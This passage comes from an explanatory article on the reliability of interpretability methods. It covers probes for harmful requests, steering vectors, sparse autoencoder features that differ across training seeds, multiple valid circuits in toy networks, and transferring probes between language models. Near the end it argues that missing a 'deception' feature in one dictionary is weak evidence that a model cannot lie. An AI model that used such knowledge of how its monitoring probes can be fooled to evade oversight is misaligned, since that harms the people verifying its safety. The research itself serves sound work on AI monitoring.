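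The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from other sources. On another benchmark, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to whether a prompt seems harmful. In many data sets, harmful and harmless prompts use different words, so a probe that only detected keywords would look just as good.

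The mix of cases under a label can mislead in the same way. In one experiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) defines a direction as the difference between a model's average representations of questions it answered correctly and questions it did not. Abstentions made up most of the second group: 82% for a LLaMA model, 92% for a Qwen model and 68% for a Gemma model. The direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline to answer from those it will get right, so it might measure caution rather than knowledge.

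### Steering along a direction

Steering a model means adding a vector v to its representation to change its output. If two models make identical predictions, then for any vector added to one, there is a vector that has the same effect on the other's log-ratios. Steering vectors and probes convert between the models by different rules, however. If the two representations are related by f = A f′, a probe w on the first model becomes Aᵀw on the second, while a steering vector v becomes A⁻¹v.

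In the earlier example with the labels ship, horse and deer, an embedding of (a, b) in the second model corresponded to (2a, a + b) in the first. In the first model, (1, 0) can serve as both the probe and the steering vector. Adding it to an embedding raises the log-ratio of horse to ship by 1 and does not change the log-ratio of deer to ship. In the second model, the matching probe is (2, 0) but the matching steering vector is (0.5, −0.5), which points 45° away from the probe.

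If we instead steered the second model along its probe direction by adding (0.5, 0), the horse log-ratio would still rise by 1, but the deer log-ratio would also rise by 0.5. A probe that reads a property accurately can therefore be a poor steering vector, because steering along it may also change other outputs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* therefore uses separate rules to transfer probes and steering vectors between models. The reliable test is to apply the vector to the model and measure both the intended effect and the effect on unrelated outputs.

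### Cosine similarity and single coordinates

As the three-label example showed, the cosine similarity of two inputs can change while every prediction stays the same. It can even change sign: among the four inputs that illustrated the similarity measures, stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 4 changes the cosine between (2, 1) and (2, −1) from 0.6 to −0.6. Contrastive models with varied embeddings of length one are an exception.

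Whitening the embeddings first removes most of the ambiguity. It subtracts the average embedding and applies a linear map that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Nelson and colleagues point out that this reduces an unknown linear map to a rotation or reflection, which does not change cosines. In the example, whitening turns the two inputs into (1, 1) and (1, −1) in both models, so their cosine is always 0. However, whitening gives directions with almost no variance as much weight as the main ones, so it can amplify noise.

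A rotation still mixes individual coordinates. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two runs' representations are nearly related by a linear map, whitening followed by independent component analysis makes them nearly match except for the order and signs of their coordinates, provided the analysis converges well. They applied this method to a network trained on microscope images of cells, where it separated biological variation from technical differences between batches and improved performance on new data.

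Without such a step, or a training method that favours particular axes (such as sparse heads over many tasks), we have no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean the same thing in two runs, even if their predictions are identical. Even a coordinate that reappears in every run may not match a real factor, because statistical identifiability doesn't imply structural identifiability.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

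Many researchers now interpret language models with sparse autoencoders instead of reading single coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret each dictionary vector, called a "feature", by looking at the texts on which it is active.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two runs to maximise similarity, once by input weights and once by output weights, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with 32,000 features each, trained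 on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

The language model was the same in every run, so this instability comes from the analysis method rather than the network. It adds to any difference between separately trained networks.

Features that appeared in only one run could still look meaningful. One seemed to detect abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would be active. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to fragments inside words.

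Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if a similar one appeared in at most 5%. The number of stable features depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity.

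| Type of autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (several sparsity levels at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK (keeps only the 64 largest activations) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

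The most stable type also reconstructed the representations worst. Longer training helped, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the output weights and used a different model and smaller dictionaries.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words.

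The unstable features of one run still lay mostly in the same subspace as those of another, even when no individual features matched, so they weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Many different sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, just as many coordinate systems can describe the same embeddings. In GPT-2, however, the subspace of the unstable features was equivalent to about 60% of all the dimensions, so knowing it only modestly narrows down where they lie.

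A plausible explanation isn't enough reason to trust a feature, as a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights shows. The share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. Stability distinguished the trained network from the random one far better than the explanations did.

### Many explanations for one network

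Some researchers want to explain the computation itself by finding a circuit (a part of the network that produces the behaviour) and the algorithm it carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A search of the network found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, an average of about 536 ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons fitted the neurons' activity. A second search started with two candidate algorithms and tried to match their intermediate steps to neurons. A match was perfect if interventions on the algorithm and on the network had the same effect. This search found 159 perfect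 matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training on several logical operations at once reduced both numbers, up to about four operations. This resembles the multi-task theorems, in which more tasks leave less freedom in the representation.

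The circuit test is lenient because a set of neurons may compute XOR in isolation without being responsible for it in the full network. A stricter test would also check that the neurons left out don't matter. But the matches between algorithms and neurons had passed an intervention test, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one such match. We don't know whether the same happens in large language models. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they acknowledge that all their networks were toy models.

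### Reusing a probe on another model

A probe trained on one model often works on models derived from that one. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on 800,000 examples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on the prompts from other sources.

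A 35° rotation does little harm to the old probe. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts are each normally distributed, with equal spread in every direction, and their averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart. The best probe then has an AUC of 0.96. After a 35° rotation, the old probe captures only 82% of the separation, and its AUC is 0.93. For the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Tsatsos found that the old probes captured more of the separation than the angle alone would predict, 88% to 98% instead of 82% to 86%.

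When two models are not derived from the same base model, their coordinates are usually unrelated. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose hidden representations both have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe trained on one model can be applied directly to the other. On trivia questions, a probe transferred this way did no better than guessing. Transfer worked well when each input was represented by its relation to 300 reference inputs, or "anchors", instead of by its coordinates.

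*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports similar success with a learned linear alignment. With this alignment, a probe for positive or negative sentiment trained on the smallest of three Pythia models worked almost as well on the largest as a probe trained on that model. Learning the alignment required 2,000 unlabelled texts processed by both models. But *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports less success with scores for how strongly each attention head (one of the parallel units within a transformer layer) tracks whether a statement is true to its context. The scores for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B remained only weakly correlated after the best rotation.

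| What moved | Adjustment | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia probe, between Llama and Mistral | None | AUC 0.48 | 0.97 on the same model |
| Trivia probe, between Llama and Mistral | 300 anchors | AUC 0.94 | 0.97 on the same model |
| Sentiment probe, Pythia-70m to 410m | Linear alignment | AUC 0.875 | 0.885 for a new probe |
| Truthfulness scores, Vicuna to Mistral | None | Correlation 0.10 | 1 for perfect agreement |
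| Truthfulness scores, Vicuna to Mistral | Rotation | Correlation 0.31 | 1 for perfect agreement |

These results fit the idea that models share some information but express it in different coordinates. They don't show that whole representations match, because each probe tests only one direction, and sentiment and trivia may be easier to align than other properties. Tsatsos's result also has a limit. He cites a 2024 study of a related tool, in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model worked almost perfectly on the chat version of Mistral-7B but poorly on the chat version of Gemma 2B.

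### When a representation needn't be unique

Learned representations can still be useful when they differ between models. For example, a probe can detect harmful requests in one model even if no other model has a similar direction. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up a representation, not as the list of features the model truly uses. Méloux and colleagues likewise consider a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation is good if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

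Many claims are also about one particular model, and an intervention on that model can test them. If removing a direction from its hidden representation stops it from answering a kind of question, that remains true even if equivalent models would behave differently. But Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether some interventions activate pathways that are normally inactive, and so misrepresent the mechanism even though they change the output as intended.

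The worst case in the KL divergence theorem may also be rare, since the transfer results suggest that related models agree much more than the theorem guarantees.

These are good replies to the objection that a representation must be unique to be worth studying, but they are weaker when a safety argument depends on finding every feature or circuit. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to verify, for instance, that "a model will never lie". If a third of the features in one dictionary are missing from eight others, failing to find a "deception" feature in a single dictionary is poor evidence that the model has no such feature. Similarly, if several circuits can produce a behaviour, disabling the one that researchers found may not prevent it.

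### Checks before relying on a representation

The first check is to repeat the analysis with several random seeds. If retraining the network takes too much compute, one can at least retrain the probe or autoencoder and report how many findings reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from the most reproducible features. After brief further training, these autoencoders explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

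When comparing networks, the similarity measure should ignore only the changes that don't matter to the claim.

| Claim about two networks | Changes that don't matter | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| The same properties are linearly readable | Invertible linear maps | Mean CCA, or the accuracy of probes refitted on each network |
| The same inputs have similar embeddings | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | Linear CKA, or nearest-neighbour overlap |
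| The same coordinates have the same meaning | Order, sign and scale of coordinates | Correlation between matched coordinates |

Anyone who replaces one model with another and expects the embeddings to carry over should report the logit distance as well as accuracy. In the four-label example, the logit distance revealed a difference that accuracy and KL divergence did not. They should also compare this distance with how much the logits vary across inputs, especially in the direction where they vary least, because an error that is small on average can be as large as all the variation in that direction. A large logit distance is a reason to compare the embeddings directly, but it doesn't prove that they differ by more than scale, since doubling every embedding also changes the logits. The check requires both models to have the same labels or tokens, and it covers only the last layer.

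Probes and steering vectors need new tests after every retraining, fine-tuning or distillation, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed. A useful test compares the old probe with a new one trained on the new model, and with a classifier that sees only the input text. It should include examples designed to fool the probe, such as harmless requests with alarming words. Tsatsos trained his probes on only 450 prompts, so for a property like this one, repeating the test for each new model takes little work.
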